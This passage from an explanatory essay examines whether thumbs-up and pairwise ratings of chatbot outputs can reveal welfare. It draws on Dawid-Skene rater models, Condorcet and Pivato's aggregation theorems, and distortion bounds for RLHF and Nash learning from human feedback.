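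Dawid and Skene also allow each rater's accuracy to depend on the right answer. A lenient rater might approve 95% of sound outputs but also 60% of unsound ones. This rater's thumbs-up has a weight of log(0.95/0.60) = 0.46, while their thumbs-down has a weight of log(0.40/0.05) = 2.08. The thumbs-down counts for more because this rater rarely gives one to a sound output. If a rater approves 90% of both sound and unsound outputs, their ratings have zero weight.

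Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example that combines these effects. For AI outputs, their two categories could be "dangerous" and "safe", with 20% of outputs dangerous.

| Rater | Flags dangerous outputs | Flags safe outputs | Verdict on this output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | dangerous |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | dangerous |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | safe |

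Two of the three raters flag the output, but the probability that it is dangerous is only 11%. The probability is low mostly because the third rater, who rarely misses a dangerous output, does not flag it. Even if half of all outputs were dangerous, the probability would be only 34%.

### How well it works, and when it fails

Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on five sets of crowdsourced labels for which the right answers were known. When it started from a majority vote, the algorithm had a lower error rate than simple majority voting on all five. The error rate fell from 24% to 11% when workers identified bird species and from 10% to 7% when they judged whether one sentence follows from another. When workers assessed the quality of documents, which is closer to rating a chatbot, it fell by a smaller proportion, from 35% to 30%.

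More sophisticated methods are not always safer than majority voting. On the sentence task, two rival algorithms did far worse than majority voting, with error rates of 40% and 49%. The researchers suspect that real data violated those algorithms' idealised assumptions. Dawid-Skene also makes assumptions, and Gao and Zhou (2013) warn in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* that it is sensitive to a wrong model in a way that majority voting is not.

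One of these assumptions is that raters are better than chance on average. If we reverse all eight final answers in the example with five raters and replace each person's accuracy with one minus that accuracy, Ann and Ben are right only 10% of the time, but the new solution explains the ratings exactly as well as the original. The algorithm needs the assumption because the ratings alone can't distinguish the two solutions. Passonneau and Carpenter write that if too many raters consistently give the wrong answer, the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies", although they found no sign of such raters in their own data.

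The basic model also assumes that each rater is equally accurate on easy and hard outputs, and on every subject. A programmer who judges code well and medicine badly gets one set of error rates for both. The model also treats agreement as a sign of skill, so people who share a misconception raise one another's estimated accuracy. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, show that shared errors can give the wrong answer a pooled probability close to 1, even when every rater's individual accuracy is known exactly. Their raters are language models, which now make many of the yes-or-no judgements that developers use to evaluate AI systems.

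Finally, raters must judge enough of the same items. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, 100 raters with an average accuracy of about 60% judged 1,000 items.

| Share of items each rater judged | Majority voting error | Dawid-Skene error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.9% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| 100% | 1.6% | 0.01% |

Even the sparsest row has about 20 ratings per item. A chatbot's thumbs buttons usually collect at most one rating per response, so there is no agreement between raters to measure. The method is therefore better suited to batches of outputs that developers send to several paid annotators than to ratings from ordinary use.

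### From facts to welfare

The reasoning so far assumes that all raters are answering the same question. It can fail when they aren't, as with output A from the earlier example, which got 60 thumbs up and 40 down. If these were independent votes from raters who are right 60% of the time, the odds that A is good would be 1.5^20, or about 3,300 to 1. In fact A does net harm, even though all 100 people correctly reported how it affected them.

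Methods that estimate raters' skill can make this worse. Suppose 60 people like a joking style and 40 like a plain one. They all rate the same 98 outputs, half in each style, and approve only the style they like. Dawid-Skene, started from the majority vote, treats the taste of the 60 as the right answer. With the same adjustment as before, it estimates their accuracy at 99% and the accuracy of the 40 at 1%. The 40 therefore get negative weights, and their thumbs-down on a joke counts in the joke's favour. Resetting negative weights to zero would just ignore their ratings. The algorithm cannot distinguish a minority with different tastes from people who are nearly always wrong.

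The jury theorem presupposes a fact, but this is a weaker assumption than some objections suggest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem requires an answer that is right independently of how the group is chosen, deliberates or votes, but it doesn't require a realist theory of morality. Even a standard that a society constructed for itself would do, if it was in place before the vote. Welfare can meet this condition if it means the average benefit of an output, since each person gains or loses from the output before anyone rates it. But a thumbs-up isn't necessarily a vote about welfare. The encyclopedia describes a similar ambiguity in presidential elections, where voters might be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences.

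Developers could instead ask raters whether a response does more good than harm to everyone it affects. Disagreement would then mean that some raters were mistaken, and the theorem would apply again, but only if raters were better than chance at answering. If the people who read A judged its overall effect by its effect on themselves, 60% of them would be wrong, and a larger sample would make a wrong majority verdict more likely. Users who ask for a misleading sales letter may be even less able to judge its overall effect, since they never meet the people who receive it.

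Inferring welfare from facts is safest when the people affected want the same thing and differ only in what they know. Almost nobody wants to be poisoned by cleaning products, so a more accurate verdict on whether cleaning advice is dangerous will very likely benefit everyone affected. The inference is riskier when truth is only one of several things that matter. A chatbot can give a true answer that is useless to the person who asked, or that hurts them needlessly.

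Treating ratings as measurements can help a little even where people want different things. In the earlier example, a 10% rate of independent mistakes lowered A's expected approval from 60% to 58%. A developer who knew the error rate could recover the original figure as (0.58 − 0.10)/(1 − 2 × 0.10) = 0.60. The corrected approval rate is still not a measure of welfare.

### Whether the theorem favours the public over experts

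Some writers use the jury theorem to argue that the public, rather than a panel of specialists, should decide what AI systems ought to do. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, doubt that the theorem supports this conclusion. They consider its assumptions unrealistic, and they think defenders of the democratic approach would still have to show that weaker versions of those assumptions hold in the case at hand. They also argue that experts could invoke the theorem themselves, with an electorate made up only of experts. Their last objection is that the theorem assumes the moral question has a right answer, while uncertainty about whether such answers exist is part of what motivates the democratic approach.

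The best reply to the first objection is that the mathematics doesn't support letting only experts vote. With log-odds weights, anyone whose accuracy differs from 50% adds information, and including them can't make the optimal verdict less accurate. Leaving people out helps only when all votes count equally, as in the example where adding two raters at 60% reduced a 90% expert's accuracy to 79%. A larger group can also make up for lower individual accuracy. A majority of 101 independent raters who are each right 60% of the time is right slightly more often than a majority of three independent experts at 90%.

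This reply justifies including everyone, but with unequal votes. Defenders of equal votes need another argument, such as the philosopher David Estlund's. He accepts that some people are more competent than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those excluded could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. Dawid-Skene doesn't solve the problem of identifying the more competent people on moral questions. It estimates competence by assuming that the crowd is right on average, which someone who favours rule by experts would dispute.

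The second objection is harder to answer. When raters differ only in taste, using the theorem means treating the minority's dislike as an error, as the example of the joking and plain styles shows. This counts against a possible reply, that using the theorem is harmless because the majority will probably find the right answer if there is one, and there is nothing to get wrong if there isn't.

Steingrüber and Baum suggest that a mixture of expert and public judgement may work best, at least for some uses. For a medical chatbot, clinicians might judge whether the advice is safe while patients judge whether it helped them.

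They also discuss a different argument for asking the public, that people know best what is good for them, or at least know it better than experts do. They note that this too needs evidence, because people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests. This argument still supports the thumbs-up button more naturally than the jury theorem does, because a user may well know more than any expert about whether a response was useful. But each person is then reporting on a separate fact, whether u_i(a) is above or below zero, so adding more raters doesn't make any one report more accurate.

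## The view that approval counts track total welfare in large populations

Even when there is no right answer to discover, there is a reason to count approvals: more raters can make the average report more accurate. People may want different things, and each rating may only roughly indicate how much the rater gained or lost. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel out across a large population, and the output with the most approval will be at or near the top in total welfare.

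### Majority rule when everyone has the same stake

The simplest result concerns a yes-or-no decision. Douglas Rae, in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969), asked how many members of a community must agree before a policy binds everyone. His answer was a simple majority, and Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that no other rule does as well by Rae's standard. That standard, as Marcus Pivato (2016) explains in *Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules*, was the probability that the outcome agrees with the wishes of a randomly chosen person. If everyone has the same stake in the decision, maximising this probability also maximises expected utilitarian welfare.

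The reasoning is short. Suppose k out of n people want a proposal, and each person stands to gain or lose the same amount, s. Adopting the proposal changes total welfare by

ks − (n − k)s = s(2k − n),

which is positive exactly when k is more than half of n. Majority rule therefore makes the better choice every time.

This applies to both rating formats. A thumbs-up from someone whose approval threshold is zero is a vote for showing the output instead of nothing, and a pairwise comparison is a vote for one output over another, where the stake is the difference in welfare between the two. But stakes are rarely equal across raters. For example, an answer about medication might save most readers a minute but put a few in hospital.

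### What a count captures when stakes vary at random

Weber, in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems* (1978), allowed stakes to vary. In his model, each person's utility for each option is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and every draw independent. He rated voting rules by their effectiveness:

Social utility efficiency measures how much of the possible improvement over a random choice a voting rule achieves. It equals (expected utility of the winner − expected utility of a random option) / (expected utility of the best option − expected utility of a random option), so a rule scores 1 if it always picks the best option and 0 if it does no better on average than a random choice.

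A rule scores 0% if it does no better than a lottery and 100% if it always finds the best option. Voters know nothing about how others will vote, so under approval voting they do best by approving every option they value above their own average for all the options.

| Rule | 2 options | 3 options | 10 options | Very many options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for one | 81.6% | 75.0% | 49.8% | 0% |
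| Approve exactly half | 81.6% | – | 83.0% | 86.6% |
| Approve any above average | 81.6% | 87.5% | – | – |
| Borda count | 81.6% | 86.6% | 95.3% | 100% |

These figures for large electorates come from Weber's later essay *Approval Voting* and from passages of the 1978 work that the GitHub user endolith transcribed in *Some quotes from Weber (1978)*. With three options, approval voting narrowly beats the Borda count. The essay also describes a better rule, in which voters give one option 4 points, another 3 or 1, and the last 0. That rule is 90.1% effective, so recording a little more about intensity helps only slightly in this model.

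When there are two options, a vote records only the sign of d, the difference between a person's utilities for them, and not its size. In Weber's model, the average size of d is 1/3 and the standard deviation of d is √(1/6), or 0.408. The correlation between d and its sign is the ratio of these numbers, 0.816. With this correlation, the majority in a large electorate picks the option with higher total welfare about 80% of the time.

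Adding voters doesn't improve on 80%, because it also makes the options more alike. With three options and n voters, the best option beats a typical one by an average of about 0.24/√n per person, which is 0.024 for 100 people and 0.00024 for a million. Approval voting achieves 87.5% of this lead, but the lead is very small in a large population.

### Why averaging removes noise

Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, proved a more general result for the case where each person gives every output a numerical score, v_i(a). The score can be wrong because people misjudge how much an output benefits them. Each person also scores in their own units, so one person's 5 may represent a much larger benefit than another's.

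To represent this, let u_i(a) be the person's true benefit in their own units, and let c_i be the unknown rate that converts those units into common ones. The score is v_i(a) = u_i(a) + ε_i(a), where ε_i(a) is an error. Developers would like to find the output with the highest average of c_i × u_i(a), but they can only compute the average of v_i(a). The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Conversion rates are independent from person to person, with an expected value of 1 and a variance of at most σ_c².
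- For each output, errors are independent from person to person, with an expected value of zero and a variance of at most σ_ε². They are also independent of the conversion rates.
- For each output, the average of u_i(a)² across the population is less than M².

The theorem makes no assumption about how people's true benefits arise. These benefits can cluster by age, religion or profession, and a person who benefits from one output can be more likely to benefit from another.

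Let δ be the largest acceptable shortfall in average welfare, and q the acceptable probability of a larger one. Pivato's bound on the number of people needed is

I = 8(M²σ_c² + σ_ε²)/(qδ²).

With at least that many people, the output with the highest average score has average welfare within δ of the best available, with probability at least 1 − q.

The proof starts from the gap between an output's true average and its observed average, which is the average over everyone of

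(c_i − 1) × u_i(a) − ε_i(a).

Each person's term has an expected value of zero, because c_i averages 1 and ε_i(a) averages 0. People whose gains count for more than their scores suggest therefore tend to offset people whose gains count for less. Because the terms are independent, the variance of their average is at most (M²σ_c² + σ_ε²)/I, which shrinks as the population grows.

Chebyshev's inequality then implies that, at the population size in the bound, the probability that the gap for any one output exceeds δ/2 is below q/2. The winner can fall more than δ short of the best output only if the best output's average score is more than δ/2 too low or the winner's is more than δ/2 too high. Adding the two probabilities gives a total below q.

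Pivato's example has benefits between −9 and 9, with M = 5, σ_c² = 1 and σ_ε² = 5. This is very noisy, since a typical conversion rate differs from the average rate by as much as the average itself. He sets δ at 0.2, which is 1.1% of the full range, and q at 1%. The bound is 8 × (25 + 5)/(0.01 × 0.04) = 600,000 people.

The last step of the proof has a gap. Chebyshev's inequality applies to an output chosen in advance, but the winner depends on the errors, and an output whose errors happen to favor it is more likely to win. In the 2016 paper's version of the theorem, Pivato replaces the 8 with 4 times the number of options. This makes no difference for two options, but with ten the example needs 3 million people.

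Chebyshev's inequality, however, gives a very conservative bound because it holds for any distribution. If the averaged errors follow a normal distribution, as they usually do in large groups, about 24,000 people are enough for two options and about 32,000 for ten.

Averaging still can't remove errors that raters share, such as a common tendency to overrate flattery.

### From scores to thumbs

Pivato needed another step to cover approval voting because a thumbs-up is not a numerical score. For this step, the 2016 paper uses two models of how approvals relate to benefits.

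The Selection Model allows any pattern of approvals. People can approve in blocs, and one person can approve 10% of the outputs while another approves 60%. Each person's benefit from an output they approve is a random draw from one distribution, and their benefit from an output they don't approve is a random draw from another with a lower average. The same two distributions apply to every person and every output, and all the draws are independent.

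The proof turns thumbs into scores. Give each thumbs-up the average benefit of approved outputs, G, and each thumbs-down the average benefit of the rest, B. A person's actual benefit may be well above or below this score, but the error has an expected value of zero. An output with approval rate p then has an average score of

B + p(G − B).

Since G is greater than B, the output with the highest approval rate also has the highest average score, and the theorem about noisy scores applies.

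To see how quickly the noise disappears, suppose each approver gains between 0 and 2 units of welfare and each disapprover loses between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely. Everyone affected rates two outputs, and 60% approve of the first and 58% approve of the second.

| People affected | Probability that the output with 60% approval has higher welfare |
|---|---|
| 100 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 94% |
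| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

If the second output has 45% approval instead of 58%, 100 people are enough to make the probability more than 99.9%.

Pivato proves that once the population exceeds both C₁/q and C₂/(qδ²), the approval winner has a probability below q of falling more than δ short of the best output. The constants C₁ and C₂ depend on the spread of benefits and conversion rates. When the second term is larger, halving δ quadruples the number of people needed, and halving q doubles it. This guarantee requires extreme gains and losses to be rare enough for the two distributions to have finite fourth moments. Without that condition, the winner still approaches the best output as the population grows, but Pivato gives no rate. If most of an output's harm falls on one reader in a million, a population of 10,000 will usually include none of those readers.

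The population in these results is the people affected by each output. A private chatbot reply may affect only one or two people, too few to average over. The argument applies better to answers that a chatbot gives to many people, or to general choices such as how cautious its medical advice should be.

The other approach, the Threshold Model, assumes that a person approves an output if its benefit to them reaches their threshold. Thresholds can differ between people and can depend on a person's own benefits, as when someone approves every output above their own average benefit. The model seems to solve the problem of strict and lenient raters only because it assumes that everyone rates every output and that all benefits, across people and outputs, are independent draws from a single distribution.

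That assumption makes the result much less useful. If every benefit comes from the same distribution, all outputs have nearly the same average benefit in a large population. Pivato's theorem for this model requires the best output to lead the rest by a fixed margin, however many people there are, which almost never happens when the averages are converging. Without that margin, approval voting still picks an output nearly as good as the best, but so does choosing at random. Pivato notes this problem in a similar model of ranked voting, where he calls using any voting rule "somewhat superfluous".

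Pivato credits Weber with showing that approval voting maximises welfare when there are three options and uniform utilities, while Weber's own figure is 87.5% effectiveness. These claims are compatible because, in Weber's model, the loss of welfare per person disappears as the population grows, but the probability of choosing the best option doesn't approach 1. The Selection Model supports counting thumbs more strongly because it allows large and lasting differences between outputs.

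Finer scores may not work better than thumbs in large elections, because people who want to influence the result may not use the finer scale. The 2016 paper cites a result by Núñez and Laslier that when voters can give each option any score from 0 to 1, each voter's best strategy is to give every option either 0 or 1, which turns scoring into approval voting.

### When majority comparisons find the best output

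A majority prefers a to b when the median of u_i(a) − u_i(b) is positive, while a has higher total welfare when the mean is positive. *Condorcet meets Bentham* (Pivato, 2014) calls a population "reasonable" if the mean and the median have the same sign for every pair of options. In such a population, the option with the highest total welfare beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. Any rule that always picks such a winner, including the Copeland rule, then maximises total welfare.

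Outputs A and B from the earlier example show how this condition can hold or fail. The mean of u_i(A) − u_i(B) is −0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4, regardless of how the two groups of beneficiaries overlap. If they overlap as much as expected by chance, the median is −2, so the majority prefers B. If only 5 people benefit from both outputs, the median is +2, so the majority prefers A.

The condition holds whenever the mean is more than one standard deviation from zero, because the mean and the median can't differ by more than one standard deviation and so must have the same sign. It also holds in any normal distribution with a nonzero mean, since the mean and median are equal. Pivato shows that if people's utilities are independent draws from a distribution that meets the condition, a large population will almost certainly meet it too. In his illustration, 10,000 people choosing among seven options form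 a reasonable population with probability at least 97.5%. Skewed preferences are the main danger, as when most people slightly prefer one output and a minority strongly prefers the other.

The same test works for thumbs ratings if the alternative is to show nothing and approval thresholds are zero, because more than half of people then approve an output when its median benefit is positive. Outputs A and B both fail the test, since A's median benefit is +1 but its mean is −0.6, and B's median is −1 but its mean is +0.8.

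Ordinary reward models rank outputs by their Borda scores, a rule that Pivato also analyses. Suppose that a person's benefit from an output depends, on average, only on where they rank it, so that one person's favourite is worth as much on average as another's. The best rule then gives each rank points equal to the average benefit at that rank. With three outputs and a symmetric distribution of benefits, this is the Borda count. With seven outputs and normally distributed benefits, the best points for the top four ranks are 1, 0.56, 0.26 and 0, compared with 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 under Borda. Borda therefore gives slightly too much weight to differences in the middle of the ranking and too little to those at the ends.

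### The break-even approval rate

Even the best available output may do more harm than good. To tell whether it does, one needs to know how much approval indicates that an output's benefits outweigh its harms.

With accurate ratings and approval thresholds of zero, average welfare is pg − (1 − p)h, where g is approvers' average gain and h is disapprovers' average loss. This is positive when

p > h/(g + h).

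For A, g is 1 and h is 3, so the break-even approval rate is 75%. A's approval rate is 60%, so it does net harm. For B, g is 3 and h is 1, so the break-even rate is 25%. B's approval rate is 45%, so it does net good. If a bad answer harms people 99 times as much as a good one benefits them, more than 99% of them must approve for the net effect to be good.

For a single output, the formula follows from arithmetic. Malyshev (2019), in *Optimal majority threshold in a stochastic environment*, shows when one cutoff can be used for many decisions. In the model, a society votes on a series of proposals, and each person votes for those that benefit them. Every person's gain or loss from every proposal is an independent draw from the same distribution. The cutoff that maximises expected welfare is then h/(g + h), whatever the size of the society.

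Using a 50% cutoff instead can lower welfare. For 21 voters with normally distributed benefits, Malyshev finds that majority voting noticeably lowers expected welfare when the average benefit is between 0.27 and 0.85 standard deviations below zero, a range Malyshev calls the "pit of losses". If the average is half a standard deviation below zero, for example, voters who benefit gain 0.64 standard deviations on average and those who are harmed lose 1.01, so the break-even rate is 61%. A proposal with 11 or 12 of the 21 votes would then pass, although it is expected to lower welfare.

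Developers can also use the formula to choose the weights in KTO, which trains a chatbot directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. KTO makes an output more likely when its approval rate exceeds λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U). This cutoff equals the break-even rate if developers set the ratio of λ_U to λ_D equal to the ratio of h to g. A ratio of 3 to 1 would correctly suppress A, but it would also suppress B, because the two outputs need different cutoffs.

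Suppose a fraction p of people approve of an output, which benefits those who approve by g on average and harms those who disapprove by h on average. Its average welfare is p(g + h) − h. When g and h are the same for every output, average welfare rises with p, so the ratio of g to h doesn't affect the ranking. The ratio still affects whether the top output is worth showing. If g is 1, h is 3, and approval rates range from 40% to 70%, the output with 70% approval is the best available, but it does net harm because its average welfare is −0.2.

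### When intensity depends on which side a person is on

The Selection Model assumes that the distribution of benefits among approvers is the same for every output, and likewise among disapprovers. A and B violate this assumption because g and h differ between them.

A formula shows how much this matters. Let m_i be the size of person i's gain or loss, ignoring its direction, and let s_i be +1 for someone who gains and −1 for someone who loses. With approval thresholds at zero, the average of s_i is 2p − 1, so

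average welfare = (2p − 1) × (average of m_i) + covariance of s_i and m_i.

The covariance is positive if the people who gain have more at stake on average than the people who lose, negative if they have less, and zero if they have the same amount.

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 60% | 45% |
| Average size of gain or loss | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Average welfare if the covariance were zero | +0.36 | −0.19 |
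| Covariance | −0.96 | +0.99 |
| Actual average welfare | −0.60 | +0.80 |

If we shuffled the sizes of the gains and losses at random among the 100 people, we would expect approval to rank the outputs correctly. In the example, each person who loses from A loses three times as much as each person who gains from it, and the covariance outweighs the approval rate. A larger population wouldn't help, because the difference in intensity is systematic and doesn't cancel out. With a million people in the same proportions, A would still have 60% approval and an average welfare of −0.60.

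Zero covariance isn't enough to make approval rankings correct, because the average stake can also differ between outputs. If 60% of people gain 1 from an output and the rest lose 1, average welfare is 0.2. If 55% gain 5 from another output and the rest lose 5, average welfare is 0.5, although fewer people approve.

Weber recognised the same difficulty. *Approval Voting* describes an election in which just over half the voters slightly prefer one candidate and the rest strongly prefer the other. Someone who didn't know which group they would be in would want the minority's candidate to win. But if voters act in their own interest in a single election, the majority's candidate wins under any voting system. The essay suggests that giving voters a limited number of votes to spread over several elections could change this, because they would save their votes for the decisions that matter most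 to them.

Whether intensity is unrelated to approval probably depends on the kind of output. The assumption is plausible for many choices of style, such as whether a chatbot uses bullet points, where neither side has much at stake. It is much less plausible for a joke about a small ethnic group, which may mildly amuse most readers and badly hurt a few, or for medical advice that is convenient for most patients and dangerous for those with a rare condition.

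Pivato treats the assumptions as empirical questions. In the 2016 paper, Pivato acknowledges that data contradict the assumption that voters are independent, although the results can be extended to people whose preferences are weakly correlated. Pivato recommends first surveying a representative sample to estimate how benefits are distributed, then choosing a voting rule that suits that distribution, if one exists. For A and B, a survey that measured the sizes of gains and losses would show that B is better, so counting thumbs would be unnecessary.

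## The view that yes-or-no ratings leave welfare undetermined

If we need a survey of gains and losses to show that B is better than A, then thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone can't show it. Sceptics about binary ratings think this is usually the case. Two populations can give exactly the same ratings and still be best served by different outputs, and a developer can't tell from further ratings which population is using the chatbot.

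### The same thumbs with opposite welfare

Keep every approval threshold at zero and swap the sizes of the gains and losses from A and B.

| Output | First population | Average welfare | Second population | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 gain 1, 40 lose 3 | −0.6 | 60 gain 3, 40 lose 1 | +1.4 |
| B | 45 gain 3, 55 lose 1 | +0.8 | 45 gain 1, 55 lose 3 | −1.2 |

A gets 60% approval and B gets 45% in both populations, but B is better in the first and A is better in the second. If the same people gain and lose in both, each person's ratings are also the same in both, so tracking who gave which rating doesn't help.

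Any procedure that uses only the ratings must treat the two populations alike. If it picks A with probability x, it is wrong with probability x in the first population and 1 − x in the second, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. More raters would only make the estimates of 60% and 45% more precise. Pivato's convergence theorems avoid this problem by assuming that approvers gain the same amount on average from every output, which rules out both populations.

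The same problem arises with other numbers. With thresholds at zero and no limit on the size of gains and losses, ratings determine which of two outputs is better only if everybody approves of one and disapproves of the other. Anyone who gives both the same rating might gain far more from one than from the other, and that difference could be large enough to determine which output has the higher total.

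### Distortion

That argument allows unlimited stakes, which is extreme. If benefits have a limited range, one can ask how bad the mistake could be. Social choice theorists measure this with distortion, a concept that Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, in *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, trace to Procaccia and Rosenschein's work of 2006. Let f be a rule that picks an output from a set of ratings R, and let W(a) be the average benefit of output a. Then

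distortion of f = the largest possible value of [highest W of any output] / [W of the output f picks],

where the maximum runs over all ratings R and all patterns of benefit that could have produced them. A distortion of 1 means the rule always finds the best output, and a distortion of 4 means it may deliver only a quarter of the welfare available. If the rule picks at random, the denominator is its average result.

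The ratio makes sense only if no benefit is negative, so researchers usually put benefits on a scale from 0, the worst case, to 1, the best. For A and B, a loss of 3 becomes 0, a gain of 3 becomes 1, and the neutral point becomes 0.5. Moving the zero point changes the ratio, so a distortion figure is hard to interpret without knowing the scale used.

On this scale, an approver of A could benefit by anything from 0.5 to 1, and a disapprover by anything from 0 to just under 0.5. A's average benefit therefore lies between 0.30 and 0.80, and B's between 0.225 and 0.725. If the developer picks A, B's average benefit could be up to 0.725/0.30, or about 2.4, times as high. If the developer picks B, A's could be up to 0.80/0.225, or about 3.6, times as high. A developer who knows nothing about intensity still has a reason to follow the count, because both ends of the range rise with the approval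 rate. Picking A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time lowers the worst-case ratio to about 1.5.

More generally, if everyone uses the same threshold τ on the 0-to-1 scale and the winner has approval rate p, the most the count can lose is a factor of

1/τ + 1/p − 1.

When τ is 0.5, this is 2.05 for a winner with 95% approval and 11 for one with 10%, so near-unanimous approval gives a fairly strong guarantee.

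The guarantee no longer holds when thresholds differ and nobody knows them. Suppose half the raters approve any output that benefits them by at least 0.01, and the other half approve only outputs that give them the maximum benefit of 1. The first group gets 0.01 from output A and nothing from output B. The second group gets nothing from A and 0.99 from B. A wins with 50% approval to 0%, although B provides 99 times as much total benefit.

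### Choosing the thresholds

Differences in thresholds can also help if they are random in the right way. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) cites an observation by Caragiannis and Procaccia (2011) that if each voter votes for one option, choosing each option with a probability equal to their utility for it, the expected number of votes for an option equals its total utility. With enough voters, the option with the most votes is therefore the one with the highest total utility. Caragiannis and Procaccia had software agents in mind, which can compute their own utilities and follow an instruction to vote this way.

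Suppose benefit is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The approval rate directly estimates average benefit if each rater's threshold for giving a thumbs-up is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale, regardless of how much they benefit. A person who benefits by 0.7 would then give a thumbs-up 70% of the time.

| Expected approval with random thresholds | First population | Second population |
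|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 73% |
| B | 63% | 30% |

The two populations no longer produce the same ratings, and the better output wins in each, even though each rater still gives only one bit. Ordinary users don't choose thresholds this way, so a developer would have to assign them, for example by asking some people whether a response was at all useful and others whether it was extremely useful. That works only if people can place their benefit on a common scale.

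Benadè and colleagues applied threshold approval ballots to participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on public projects, and Bhaskar and colleagues gave each voter a single random threshold. Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris (2026), in *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting*, instead give every voter the same list of t thresholds, chosen in advance. Each voter reports which two thresholds each candidate's utility falls between. The paper is about choosing committees, but picking a single output is the same as choosing a committee of one. The paper assumes that each voter's utilities for the m candidates add up to 1.

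Their deterministic rule spaces the thresholds so that each is a fixed multiple of the next, assumes each utility is at the bottom of its reported interval, and picks the committee with the highest total. The randomised version tosses a coin to choose between that committee and one drawn at random. Their upper bounds for a single winner from 100 candidates are as follows.

| Thresholds | Deterministic rule, 2(2m)^(1/t) | Randomised rule, 2m^(1/(t+1)) |
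|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 20 |
| 2 | 28 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

The first row covers the thumbs-up button with a shared, known threshold. The bound of 400 is loose, but no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 98. If the threshold is above 1/99, every voter might approve nothing, getting zero from the chosen candidate and 1/99 from each of the others, which makes the distortion infinite. If it is 1/99 or lower, every voter might approve two candidates, getting 1/99 from the chosen one and 98/99 from the other. Adding a second threshold removes most of the distortion. Latifian and colleagues also prove that, for committees of a fixed size, no choice of thresholds can improve on these growth rates.

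### What comparisons leave open

Pairwise comparisons also leave welfare undetermined. Halpern and colleagues point out that even with two responses, the share of people who prefer each one does not determine which has higher welfare. The exception is when the probability of choosing a response rises linearly with its advantage, for the same reason that random thresholds work.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one output to another is an S-shaped function of the difference in benefit. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person has their own benefits u, between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the logistic function. The number η measures how consistently people choose what benefits them more. If someone picks the worst possible output over the best possible one 1% of the time, η is about 4.6.

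Suppose 18.7% of people get the full benefit of 1 from output a and nothing from any other output. The remaining 81.3% get nothing from a and 0.1 from each of the others. At η = 4.6, every comparison splits 50–50, because the few people who almost always choose output a offset the many who lean slightly the other way. The average benefit is 0.187 for output a and 0.081 for every other output. A developer who gets only one comparison per person can't tell which output is a, however many people take part. If there are many outputs, the developer will almost certainly pick a different one, and the average benefit will be lower by a factor of 2.3.

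Making the majority's benefit smaller, and adjusting the group sizes to match, brings the loss up to

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)),

which is 2.34 at η = 4.6. The paper proves that no method can guarantee less than this when each person makes one comparison and there are many outputs. When people make several comparisons each, the bound still holds for any method that doesn't favour an output that loses to every other.

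Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, achieves this bound exactly. It skips the reward model and treats training as a game in which two chatbots each produce an output and a randomly chosen rater says which is better. The aim is a chatbot that at least ties with every rival. If one output beats all others by majority, the solution without any penalty is to produce only that output. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the solution is to choose randomly among several outputs.

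The proof is short. On the S-shaped curve, an extra unit of benefit never shifts a choice by more than Lη, where L = 1/4 is the slope of σ in the middle. Averaged from the middle to either end of the range, the shift is ℓη, where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η. It follows that the share of people who prefer x to y, minus one half, is at most

η × [L × W(x) − ℓ × W(y)].

Let x come from the Nash-trained chatbot and y from the chatbot with the highest possible welfare. The first chatbot at least ties with the second, so the average of the expression can't be negative. The highest possible welfare is therefore at most L/ℓ times the Nash-trained chatbot's welfare, where L/ℓ is the formula above.

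### Why standard training can do much worse

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to comparisons and train the chatbot on its scores. Without a penalty for moving away from the base model, RLHF picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion is then at least about η when η is large, and at most the square of the Nash bound, which is 5.5 at η = 4.6. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) lowered the upper bound to twice the Nash bound, or 4.7 at the same η. They proved the same upper bound for the Copeland rule, which corresponds to taking a majority vote on each pair before training.

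They also show that plurality, which counts only first choices, can reduce welfare by a factor that grows exponentially with η, up to a limit set by the number of candidates. Without noise, the rules rank in the opposite order when utilities add up to 1, because plurality then has the best worst-case guarantee of any deterministic rule, while the Borda and Copeland rules have none.

RLHF's distortion can also grow exponentially with η when there is a limit on how far the chatbot can move from its base model. The following numbers fit the paper's construction, again with η = 4.6.

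| Output | Benefit to 4% of people | Benefit to 96% | Average benefit | Share preferring it to c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.96 | – |

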